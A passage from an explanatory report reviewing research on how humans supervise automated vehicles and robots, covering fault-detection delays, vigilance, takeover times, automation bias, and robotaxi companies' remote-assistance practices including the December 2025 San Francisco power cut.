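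The drivers liked the combined display best, scoring it 78 out of 100 for usability, against 65 for the cameras and 51 for the LiDAR alone. The driving results are much less clear. An average lap took 144 seconds with the combined display, 149 with the cameras and 168 with the LiDAR, and only the difference between the combined display and the LiDAR was significant. Collisions averaged 1.5 per lap with the cameras, 1.6 with the combined display and 1.9 with the LiDAR, and none of these differences was significant. Kuczma and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that the combined display was faster than both of the others and "maximizes safety margins".

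The analysis also removed about 7% of the data as outliers, so that extreme manoeuvres would not skew the results. This is normal when comparing typical laps, but in a safety study the extreme manoeuvres may be the most interesting part.

The trial provides little evidence about the effect of distance itself. The drivers sat in the same car park as the vehicle, and the video transmitter added at most 25 ms of delay, although nobody measured the total delay. The trial also included no comparison runs driven from inside the vehicle and no vehicle faults for the drivers to find.

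In an online study with 150 people, Boker and Lanir found that a view from above sometimes made it harder to detect important features of a scene. Kuczma and colleagues present their trial as a challenge to this finding, but both results could easily be right, because Boker and Lanir's participants watched while Kuczma's drove between cones. An overhead view may help someone judge the gap between a bumper and a cone but also make a child at the kerb look like one more cluster of dots. A company choosing a display for supervisors who mostly watch should probably give more weight to Boker and Lanir's study.

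### When supervisors decide to step in

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied how supervisors time their interventions by having 27 people watch a remote robot explore four simulated tunnels. The robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour. In each tunnel the robot eventually ran into trouble, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. The supervisor could intervene once, by marking a point on the map for the robot to head for. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored as a result.

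Eleven novices intervened significantly earlier than the eleven people with moderate experience and the five with a lot. The experienced supervisors tended to wait and see whether the robot would free itself, and one of them thought afterwards that waiting even longer might have been better. The robot travelled farther after interventions by people with moderate experience or a lot of it than it did after novices' interventions or when left alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. Yet the novices were as confident in their decisions as the most experienced group, and more confident than those with moderate experience.

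The experiment recorded when people acted, not when they noticed a fault, so it doesn't establish that novices notice faults sooner. An expert may have seen the trouble at the same moment as a novice, or earlier, and decided to give the robot another ten seconds. The measured time combines noticing, diagnosis and decision, and experience seems to have changed mainly the decision. The rule of one intervention per tunnel probably encouraged waiting too, since nobody could correct a hasty choice. Waiting does little harm when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but someone supervising a car that is drifting towards a kerb would need to act quickly.

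The third tunnel is the most interesting for silent failures because the robot made a mistake but kept moving normally instead of getting stuck. At a junction, it turned into a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few of the supervisors recognised the mistake and corrected it. Overall, human intervention in this tunnel left the robot worse off than no intervention. The supervisors had the information they needed on a map showing where the robot had been, but no sign of trouble prompted them to look for it.

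With only five experts, these results are suggestive at best. Each person made four of the 108 interventions, but the statistical analysis appears to treat them all as independent, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

### People standing next to the robot

Experiments with people next to a robot can time the first reaction to a fault much more finely, because the face often shows it. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) let people believe they were teaching a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta from a crate. The arm placed the first box correctly and dropped the second. Two coders reviewed the video frame by frame. Among the 19 people in the main analysis, the first visible change in the face came on average 0.5 seconds after the point at which the coders were certain the error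 was happening.

The aim was for a computer to recognise the error from the person's face. The computer took longer, 3.25 seconds on average, partly because its program looked at almost four seconds of expressions at a time to avoid reacting to every twitch. It also raised about 0.6 false alarms per trial, because people's faces also change when a robot does something right. In a second test, five new people watched the arm sort pipes into bins. They reacted at about the moment the coders became certain, or sometimes earlier, because they could see the arm heading the wrong way. The program needed almost six seconds and missed about a quarter of the errors.

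People can notice a robot's error without showing it. All 23 people in the pasta experiment said that they had seen an error, but two of them showed no visible reaction. A reaction alone also doesn't stop an error. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, went on to build a robot that paused and asked how things were going when it detected a suspicious expression or remark, and compared it with one that relied on people to report errors aloud. Twenty-eight people each worked with one of the two robots, first building a bench and then packing boxes. During assembly, detection took 9.0 seconds with the first robot and 11.2 seconds with the second. During packing, it took 4.8 and 6.7 seconds.

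Even the faster times are long for people working within reach of the robot. Part of the reason is that during assembly they were building a bench and not always looking at the arm, while during packing they had little to do but watch. Some also hesitated to report errors. One had not planned to report an error at all because they were not confident the robot could fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong. These times should not be applied to cars, because a safety driver can brake without describing the fault. But they do show how many seconds can pass between seeing an error and acting on it.

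Outside the laboratory, even people's first reaction to a robot error can be slow. In the field study *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university corridor for about three weeks to serve passers-by. The 49 participants experienced 43 errors, some planned and some not, such as leaving out the coffee capsule or failing to press the button. People reacted visibly to 42 of the errors, but took 18.8 seconds on average to do so.

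The 19-second average had a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, almost twice the mean, so a few very slow reactions must have pulled it up, and a typical reaction was probably much faster. Some of the difference between half a second in the laboratory and 19 seconds in the corridor also comes from how reactions were timed. Timing in the laboratory started when the coders were certain of the error, but in the corridor it started as soon as a customer could have recognised it. Differences in attention probably explain much of the rest. People used their phones in 38% of the visits and filmed the robot in 44%, and returning customers tended to look away or leave the robot to its work.

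Stiber and colleagues found that such reactions are both signal and noise. Almost every error produced a reaction, but people also reacted to friends, passers-by, phones and correct actions by the robot. Some customers mistook correct behaviour for a fault, such as the firm grip with which the robot was designed to hold a cup. Others tried to help and caused new errors. Groups talked far more than single customers, both about the errors and about other things. They volunteered useful details about 96% of the errors, compared with 15% for single customers. For a machine that has to decide whether to stop, a bystander's surprise is therefore little more than a reason to check for an error.

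### Comparing the two positions directly

None of the experiments above timed how quickly people beside a robot and people at a screen responded to the same faults with the same stop button. Researchers have compared people near a robot with people at a distance, but often to answer other questions. *Investigating Human Perceptions of Robot Capabilities in Remote Human-Robot Team Tasks*, by Canning, Donahue and Scheutz, reviews several such comparisons, and the results conflict. In one, people trusted a robot in the room more than a robot on video. In another, people rated a life-size robot on video much the same for trustworthiness and competence as the same robot in person. A third found that people sometimes issued more commands to a robot nearby. As the paper describes them, these studies measured opinions, commands and success at a task, not the time it took to notice a fault.

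The pasta experiment and the field trials described by Mutzenich measured different things, so their results cannot supply the missing comparison. The half second in the pasta experiment is the time people took to change expression after an obvious accident, while the 29 seconds in the field trials is the time remote operators needed to understand why a distant vehicle had called for help. The people, machines and faults also differed, and any of these could account for the gap.

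The separate experiments give a rough sense of scale. Delays of 150 to 300 ms matter a great deal for steering, but someone who only watches sees a fault just that much later. Some customers beside the coffee robot probably noticed its errors many seconds late because they weren't paying attention. An attentive remote supervisor could therefore quite plausibly notice a visible fault before a distracted person beside the machine. If both are attentive and the fault is plain on camera, the person on the scene should notice it first, but by little more than the delay.

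Faults that the camera does not convey well, such as a vibration, a smell or a slight pull to one side, are a harder case. Being present could be a large advantage here, but the experiments on delay and displays cannot measure it because they did not include such faults. The flight simulator experiments on engine failures may come closest, since switching off the motion removes a bodily cue but leaves the instruments in place, much as moving a driver to a desk would. Losing the motion did little harm, but the pilots knew that a failure was coming.

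## Experiments on attention, takeover and trust in automation

A safety driver has better cues than a remote supervisor, but the cues help only if the driver is paying attention, and people find it hard to keep watching a machine that seldom fails. The Royal Air Force had this problem with its radar operators in the 1940s and asked for research on it. The psychologist Norman Mackworth took up the work and, according to Shalev in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator's shift should be.

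Mackworth's volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported whenever it made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more gradually for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Others have since observed it in people who monitor semi-automated trains, industrial plants, and computer networks for intruders. The 10% figure may understate the problem for safety drivers, who may wait weeks for a serious fault, whereas the pointer made a double step every few minutes.

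Mackworth's volunteers had to find every signal themselves, whereas a supervisor of automation has to find only the faults that the automation misses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people did this in a simple flight simulation on a PC. The volunteers kept an aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions and caught some of them. For some volunteers the routine's reliability stayed either high or low, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine switched.

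Parasuraman and colleagues call this effect *complacency*. Much of it seems to have come from the routine's predictability rather than from too much faith in a good machine, since some of the people with an unchanging routine had a consistently poor one. Workload also mattered. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The complacent volunteers had two other tasks, and it was not foolish of them to neglect the one that the automation appeared to be handling. A safety driver officially has no other task, but can easily take one up by using a phone.

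People who stop checking also lose track of the situation. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using rules taken from human experts, and then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working, and Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss to the change from doing the task to watching it. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with 30 people, leaving the computer to carry out the task also made it harder for people to recover when the computer failed.

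### Seeing a hazard and not acting

Drivers can look at a hazard and still fail to respond. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, report three test-track experiments by Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automated driving for half an hour before the car in front changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. They apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

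*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a simulator study, found a milder form of the same problem. Drivers supervising a Level 2 car without holding the wheel were not consistently slower to look at hazards such as pedestrians. But they braked or steered later than people driving by hand, which left less time before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted in anticipation. People in both studies seem to have noticed the event but then failed, or been slow, to diagnose it or decide what to do.

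### How long people take to resume control

Researchers have measured takeover time far more often than anything else about supervising automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from a critical event on the road, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions. A car at 25 mph travels about 30 metres in that time.

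Average takeover times for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds between conditions. Individuals also varied within each condition, and they varied more where the average was longer. As Zhang and colleagues say, crashes come from the slowest responses, which an average does not show. The published averages are also too low, because they leave out drivers who never respond and so have no takeover time.

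Many of the experiments compared two conditions that differed in only one respect. These comparisons give the best evidence of what lengthens or shortens a takeover:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
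| Looking at a hands-free task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the takeover request | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each rest on five studies or fewer.

Takeover time depends on the time budget, so it does not measure how fast people can react. Drivers who have time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The longest average in the collection, almost 20 seconds, came from drivers who had been given a 60-second countdown. Drivers' use of spare time may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although reactions generally slow as people get older. A fast takeover is not always a good one, since some of the quickest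 drivers braked or steered dangerously hard.

Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know that they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower to react than they would be on a road, but they also know that somebody is watching them and that something will probably happen.

### When the car gives no warning

Only 34 of the 520 conditions had no takeover request, so takeover studies provide much more evidence about how quickly people respond to an alarm than about silent failures. TU Dresden (2022) put the share of published papers on failures without a takeover request at under 10%. When experimenters tested the same situation with and without a request, drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner with one. Across all conditions, however, the average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without (2.40 seconds).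 The conditions without a request mostly involved Level 2 cars, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road, while drivers who got a request were more likely to be busy with something else.

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested such failures in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*. NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks, such as reading email. Thirty people sat in a moving simulator of a car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. Twelve times per person, the automation switched off without warning and turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees, so that the car began to drift. In one drive, people only had to watch the road and read words aloud from roadside signs. In the other, they also did a touch-screen puzzle, finding the arrow that pointed upwards.

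The drivers caught all 360 failures. They took an average of 1.49 seconds when they were only watching the road and 2.18 seconds when they were also doing the puzzle. (The paper's text seems to swap these two numbers, but the puzzle clearly slowed people down.) In 50 of the 356 usable cases, the centre of the car left its lane before the driver regained control, and 35 of those 50 happened during the puzzle.

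Drivers noticed failures sooner in bends, where the car visibly stopped following the road, than on straight stretches. They took over after an average of 1.52 seconds in bends and 2.41 seconds on straight stretches. Yet 32 of the 50 lane departures happened in bends, because drivers had less time to correct the car's course.

The drivers detected every failure, but conditions were close to ideal. Louw and colleagues had told them to expect failures, and one came about every two minutes. A symbol on the dashboard also changed when the automation switched off, so the failures were not completely silent, and the drivers checked the dashboard often. They got faster with practice, from 2.21 seconds for the first failure in a set of three to 1.57 seconds for the third. Louw and colleagues expect real drivers to be slower and to miss some failures.

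In another simulator, 32 people did much worse at a similar task. When the car's steering system reached its limit in a bend, none of them kept the car out of the oncoming lane, according to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, including the time to get their hands back to the wheel. That is not especially slow, but the bend allowed less time. Takeover time is useful only when compared with the time a fault leaves the driver, and few of these experiments chose faults to match those in real cars.

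The same 32 people also experienced "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for no reason. Pressing the accelerator would have overridden it, but 25 of them didn't, although half of the group had read an explanation of the system like the one in an owner's manual. The braking was impossible to miss, so those 25 either did not know what to do or did not remember in time.

DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, describes a test-track experiment with a slower fault. People read books or answered email while the car drifted gradually into the oncoming lane with no warning. Level 3 cars allow such tasks, so a driver who missed the drift would not have broken any rule. TU Dresden, which worked with DEKRA, concluded that even people who monitor the car cannot be relied on to take over correctly, and that a side task makes failure considerably more likely.

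### Accepting the machine's answer

A supervisor in the loop instead has to decide whether to believe the answer the machine offers when it stops. *Automation bias* can lead the supervisor to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Silent failures make errors of omission more likely.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how people take advice in a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change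 their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants' knowledge and experience of AI affected how often they changed their answers after advice from the algorithm. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

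The data show the curve but do not fully support the explanation for it. Changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, because the advice was often right. In the practice rounds participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing should listen to a well-tested adviser. There is also little data at the top of the scale, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The experiment shows that reliance on AI varies with background by several percentage points, but it cannot show which group relied on AI the right amount.

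Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring bias itself. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The cadets followed the algorithm's advice to a wrong answer, including by changing a right one, in 3.9% of the easier rounds, against 9.0% for the civilians. The rounds counted in these percentages include those in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age and practice scores.

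They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, since they got 77% right in practice and the civilians got 52%. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this advantage, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets did take more account of the adviser's supposed quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs in between 11% and 12% of rounds with either.

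Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust of the algorithm a far bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to count people who were already right and kept their answer as having rejected correct advice. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds and received the algorithm's advice in about 45% of them, or about 1,580 rounds in total. The comparison uses 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include every round with such advice, even those where the algorithm only confirmed the person's first answer.

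The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after an adviser had given advice. Following wrong advice may be the greater danger for a crew deciding whether to fire, as in the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, but when a car fails to detect a school bus, the danger is that the person watching it gets no alert.

### Why a better machine can be harder to supervise

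As Koopman and Osyk warned of self-driving cars, improving a machine can make its supervisor less effective. A supervisor who sees fewer faults expects fewer, so they pay less attention and get less practice at dealing with them. Human-factors researchers call this the irony of automation. The experiments above give some support for both effects. The drivers on Volvo's test track had learned in half an hour to expect the car to cope, and the drivers in the studies Zhang collected were about a second slower when a takeover was their first.

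The harm depends on how much worse the supervisor gets as the machine improves. In an invented example, a machine makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches 60% of them, so eight get through. Engineers then halve the machine's errors to 10. If the supervisor's catch rate drops to 40%, six get through. If it drops to 20%, eight get through, as before. None of the experiments measures how the catch rate changes as errors become rarer in a machine as reliable as a robotaxi. A laboratory can't easily do this, because volunteers would have to watch for months to see a handful of faults.

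Some evidence suggests that a decline in catch rate is avoidable. In the 1993 flight simulation, the volunteers whose only task was monitoring did it well. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This suggests that supervisors need some reason to keep checking, though it doesn't justify making automation erratic.

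### Trying to keep supervisors attentive

Driver monitoring, usually with a camera that tracks the eyes or a sensor that detects hands on the wheel, is the most common remedy in cars. It addresses the most obvious failure, a driver who isn't looking, like the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Looking at the road clearly helps, since lane departures in Louw's simulator more than doubled when the puzzle drew people's eyes away from it. But the reminders in Victor's experiments achieved everything such a system could, and more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a stationary car, but not whether the driver expects to have to steer round it.

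Engineers can also have the computer supervise the driver. In a simulator experiment with 91 people, de Winter and co-workers compared supervising automation with driving by hand while a computer tracked the driver's eyes and took control only if needed. In the second arrangement, the driver stays in practice and the computer does the monitoring, which people find tedious. This approach needs a driver in the car, so a company that aims to remove the driver can't use it.

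Experiments disagree on whether giving the supervisor something active to do helps. In Endsley's experiments, people who kept some control recovered better from failures. But extra tasks made the volunteers in the 1993 experiment complacent, and the arrow puzzle made Louw's drivers slower. The effect probably depends on the type of task. Reading roadside signs aloud kept people's eyes on the road, where they could see the car drift, while the puzzle had drivers looking at something irrelevant. A useful task for a safety driver, such as naming the next hazard, would require watching the traffic.

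Mackworth was originally concerned with shortening shifts, and since much of the decline comes in the first half hour, frequent breaks ought to help. He found that even a telephone call during the watch could restore performance. In a later simulator experiment, about 30 people watched films while their car drove itself for ten minutes, then an hour, then ten minutes again, and took over at the end of each period. The results favoured several short periods over one long one. Another series of experiments found that long automated drives changed the drivers' state, but that this change did not affect how well they took over. The traffic situation had a large effect.

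Half-hour shifts may be too long. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment, and drivers in Victor's study crashed after 30. Very short shifts would create another problem, because each change puts someone in the seat who has not seen the last few minutes of traffic.

Planted test events, meaning deliberate faults that the supervisor has to catch, have the best support, though it is mostly indirect. They would give supervisors practice at taking over and keep them expecting faults, which they lose when a machine rarely fails. People responded about a second faster to a second takeover than to a first, and half a second faster when they could anticipate one. Louw's drivers met a fault every two minutes and caught them all. None of these experiments shows how long the benefit lasts when the tests come once a day instead of every two minutes, or whether supervisors learn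 to spot the tests and relax about everything else. Planting a fault in a real car in traffic is also dangerous, and although a test track is safer, drivers know when they are on one.

### From the driver's seat to the desk

The experiments on vigilance, complacency and automation bias apply to remote supervisors at least as well as to people on the scene, because nearly all the volunteers sat at a screen. It is less certain that the results extend to safety drivers. A moving car produces jolts and noises that Mackworth's volunteers did not get from watching a pointer, and fear of a crash may keep a driver more alert than any experiment could.

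Takeover times transfer less easily to remote operation. They include the time a driver needs to put down a phone and get hands and feet to the controls, and they come from drivers who could see the road at once by looking up. A remote driver already at the controls might save some of that time but would face the delay of the link. A remote assistant called to an unfamiliar scene would need much longer to understand it. The effects should still go in the same direction. Practice ought to make remote staff faster, and an audible alert should reach them sooner than a silent message on a screen. Louw's perfect detection rate is the result least likely to hold for remote staff, because the drivers could feel the car begin to drift.

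Planted tests suit remote supervisors better. A control centre can show a supervisor a recorded or simulated fault that looks just like a live one, without endangering anyone. But this works only for someone whose job is to watch, so it would not work for a remote assistant who only answers requests.

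## How robotaxi fleets use remote staff

Most remote staff at robotaxi companies wait for a car to send a request, answer it and move on to the next car. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares this job at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises human truck drivers. Aurora was one of seven companies that Senator Markey questioned about remote staff in February 2026. Their replies, which his office published together, are the best public record of how the work is organised, but they leave out some of the most important numbers.

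### From the car's question to the human answer

A Waymo car requests help when its software cannot classify a scene with certainty, or when it could proceed but a second opinion might help. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a dispatch system then looks for a free agent certified for that type of question. Some questions are trivial, such as whether the last passenger left the cabin clean, while others are about how to get around an obstacle. The agent studies images from the car, enters an answer and becomes available for another request. The car checks the answer against its own sensors before using it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it.

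The car keeps making its own decisions while the remote agent considers a request, and Waymo says the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before the agent answers. The agent is in the loop only when the car waits for an answer.

Other companies use remote staff slightly differently. A Motional car stops and sends an agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace, for instance with two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area. May Mobility's agents approve manoeuvres outside the car's normal driving rules. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February it had used the tool only in training.

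### What the seven companies disclosed

The senator asked how often cars call on remote staff, per mile or per trip, and how often the staff's response changes what the car does. None of the seven companies told him. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that a raw count means little because cars resolve so many requests themselves. May Mobility objected that comparisons could mislead because companies count sessions differently. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but each could still publish its own trend and define what it counts.

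Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so outsiders cannot tell whether its cars need help less often or just for different reasons.

The senator also asked about crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential.

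The companies were more open about latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these figures, partly through follow-up questions:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 ms | not published |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
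| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | not published |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | withheld | withheld |
| Tesla | withheld | withheld |

Motional's round-trip delay of 380 ms is shorter than the 500 ms for Waymo's overseas agents, although its one-way delay looks long. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and the company did not give the senator a worst-case figure.

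The senator asked how long it takes from the car's request until a person starts dealing with it, but most of the companies that replied with a number gave only the signal's transit time. Waymo said the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. For a car waiting at a junction, this total matters much more than the signal delay.

A better reason to worry about overseas staff may be their knowledge of American road rules. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and must have a Philippine driving licence, but don't need an American one. The senator's office found no other company with a similar policy. Waymo says it trains these agents on local road rules and gives the most complex tasks to a US team.

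The companies also differ in how long they expect people to concentrate. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's agents get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Mackworth's results on long watches apply only loosely here, because an agent who answers one question after another is not searching for rare signals. The work may be more like Mackworth's watches on a quiet night shift.

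### How many cars one agent can serve

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is too few people to steer all the cars at once, but the ratio is much weaker evidence that the cars seldom need help. Human Progress, a website, takes it as proof that the cars handle nearly everything alone, and contrasts it with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles before they loosened the rule.

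Waymo has not published how long its remote agents take to handle a request. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute, or about 200,000 a day. Waymo's cars were providing about 40 rides and driving about 400 miles per minute, averaged over the week, so the agents could have answered three requests for every ride, or one for every three miles, without falling behind.

If cars send one request every ten miles, the agents receive 40 a minute, which keeps 20 of the 70 busy. At 120 a minute, 60 agents would be busy, and if the requests came at random, the average wait would still be under a second. Waits grow quickly once requests exceed the 140 a minute that the agents can handle. At 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait more than four minutes.

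The real pool is less flexible than this. The 70 agents include the team that deals with collisions and the police, and each agent can take only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. Demand also varies during the day.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February, reaching about 4,000 vehicles in October, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its reported target for the end of this year is 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state data that Waymo provided about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September. In February, it provided about 57,000 a day across all its cities. Counting rides understates the work of remote staff, because nearly half of Waymo's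 miles in California now carry no passenger and an empty car can also get stuck.

The figure of 70 agents is too old to compare with the October fleet. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, and staffing to fall with them. If each car drove as much as before, requests per mile would have to fall by 85% for 70 agents to serve 20,000 cars with the same workload. That may be achievable, but if all the cars sent a request at once, each agent would be responsible for 286 cars instead of 43.

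### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases it also sent a request for confirmation, and the car waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests to remote staff rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving off by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another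 Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure is for stops rather than cars, and ordinary congestion caused some of them.

The queue model gets the general pattern right but not the numbers. In its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and blamed the delays on a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. Suppose that every crossing produced a request and that half of them came in the hour after 5 pm. That makes 58 a minute, or 98 with the 40 assumed for normal business. Seventy agents who took 30 seconds per request could have kept up. If they took 45 seconds, their capacity would drop to 93 a minute and a backlog would build. A backlog would also build if only half the agents had the right certificate. Cars that normally settle most requests themselves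 were also waiting for a person, so they no longer relieved the queue. Determining which of these mattered most would require Waymo's logs.

This queue cannot explain the longest delays. Even if all 829 cars had been waiting at once, agents answering 93 requests a minute would have cleared them in nine minutes. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 pm and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. Another caller spent 53 minutes on the hotline, mostly on hold. These people were waiting for a telephone operator or a recovery crew, so better answers to the cars' questions would not have helped them directly. However, a summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation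 authority, records that Waymo attributed slow answers on the hotline to the same surge.

Like on-scene operators, the firefighters and ambulance crews could see at once that a car was in the way, but they usually had no quick way to move it, and the people who might have moved it remotely were hard to reach. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car by hand, but the city's records contain at least four, so a company's own log can evidently miss some of what happens around its cars. SFMTA believes its own staff were too busy to write everything down, so the city's count may also be low.

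Problems continued after the service stopped, because cars still had to get through dark junctions to park or return to the depot. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the largest number came between 6 and 8 pm. Not all of them began with the surge, as the first fire crew at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic at about 2:20 pm.

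Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He is right that managers could have reacted sooner, and Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in this type of request. But the rule that made cars wait was part of the software's design, which Waymo adopted as a precaution when the fleet was small and has since changed. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said at the March hearing that the company can tell cars about a regional power cut, after which "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

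This is probably the right change, given the earlier rule for when a human veto is worthwhile. That rule treats the harm from delay as fixed, but in a fleet the harm depends on how many other cars are waiting. A confirmation that takes three seconds on a normal day may be worth having, but it may do more harm than good when it takes five minutes. The drawback is that cars now cross dark junctions without a human check just when other drivers are behaving erratically.

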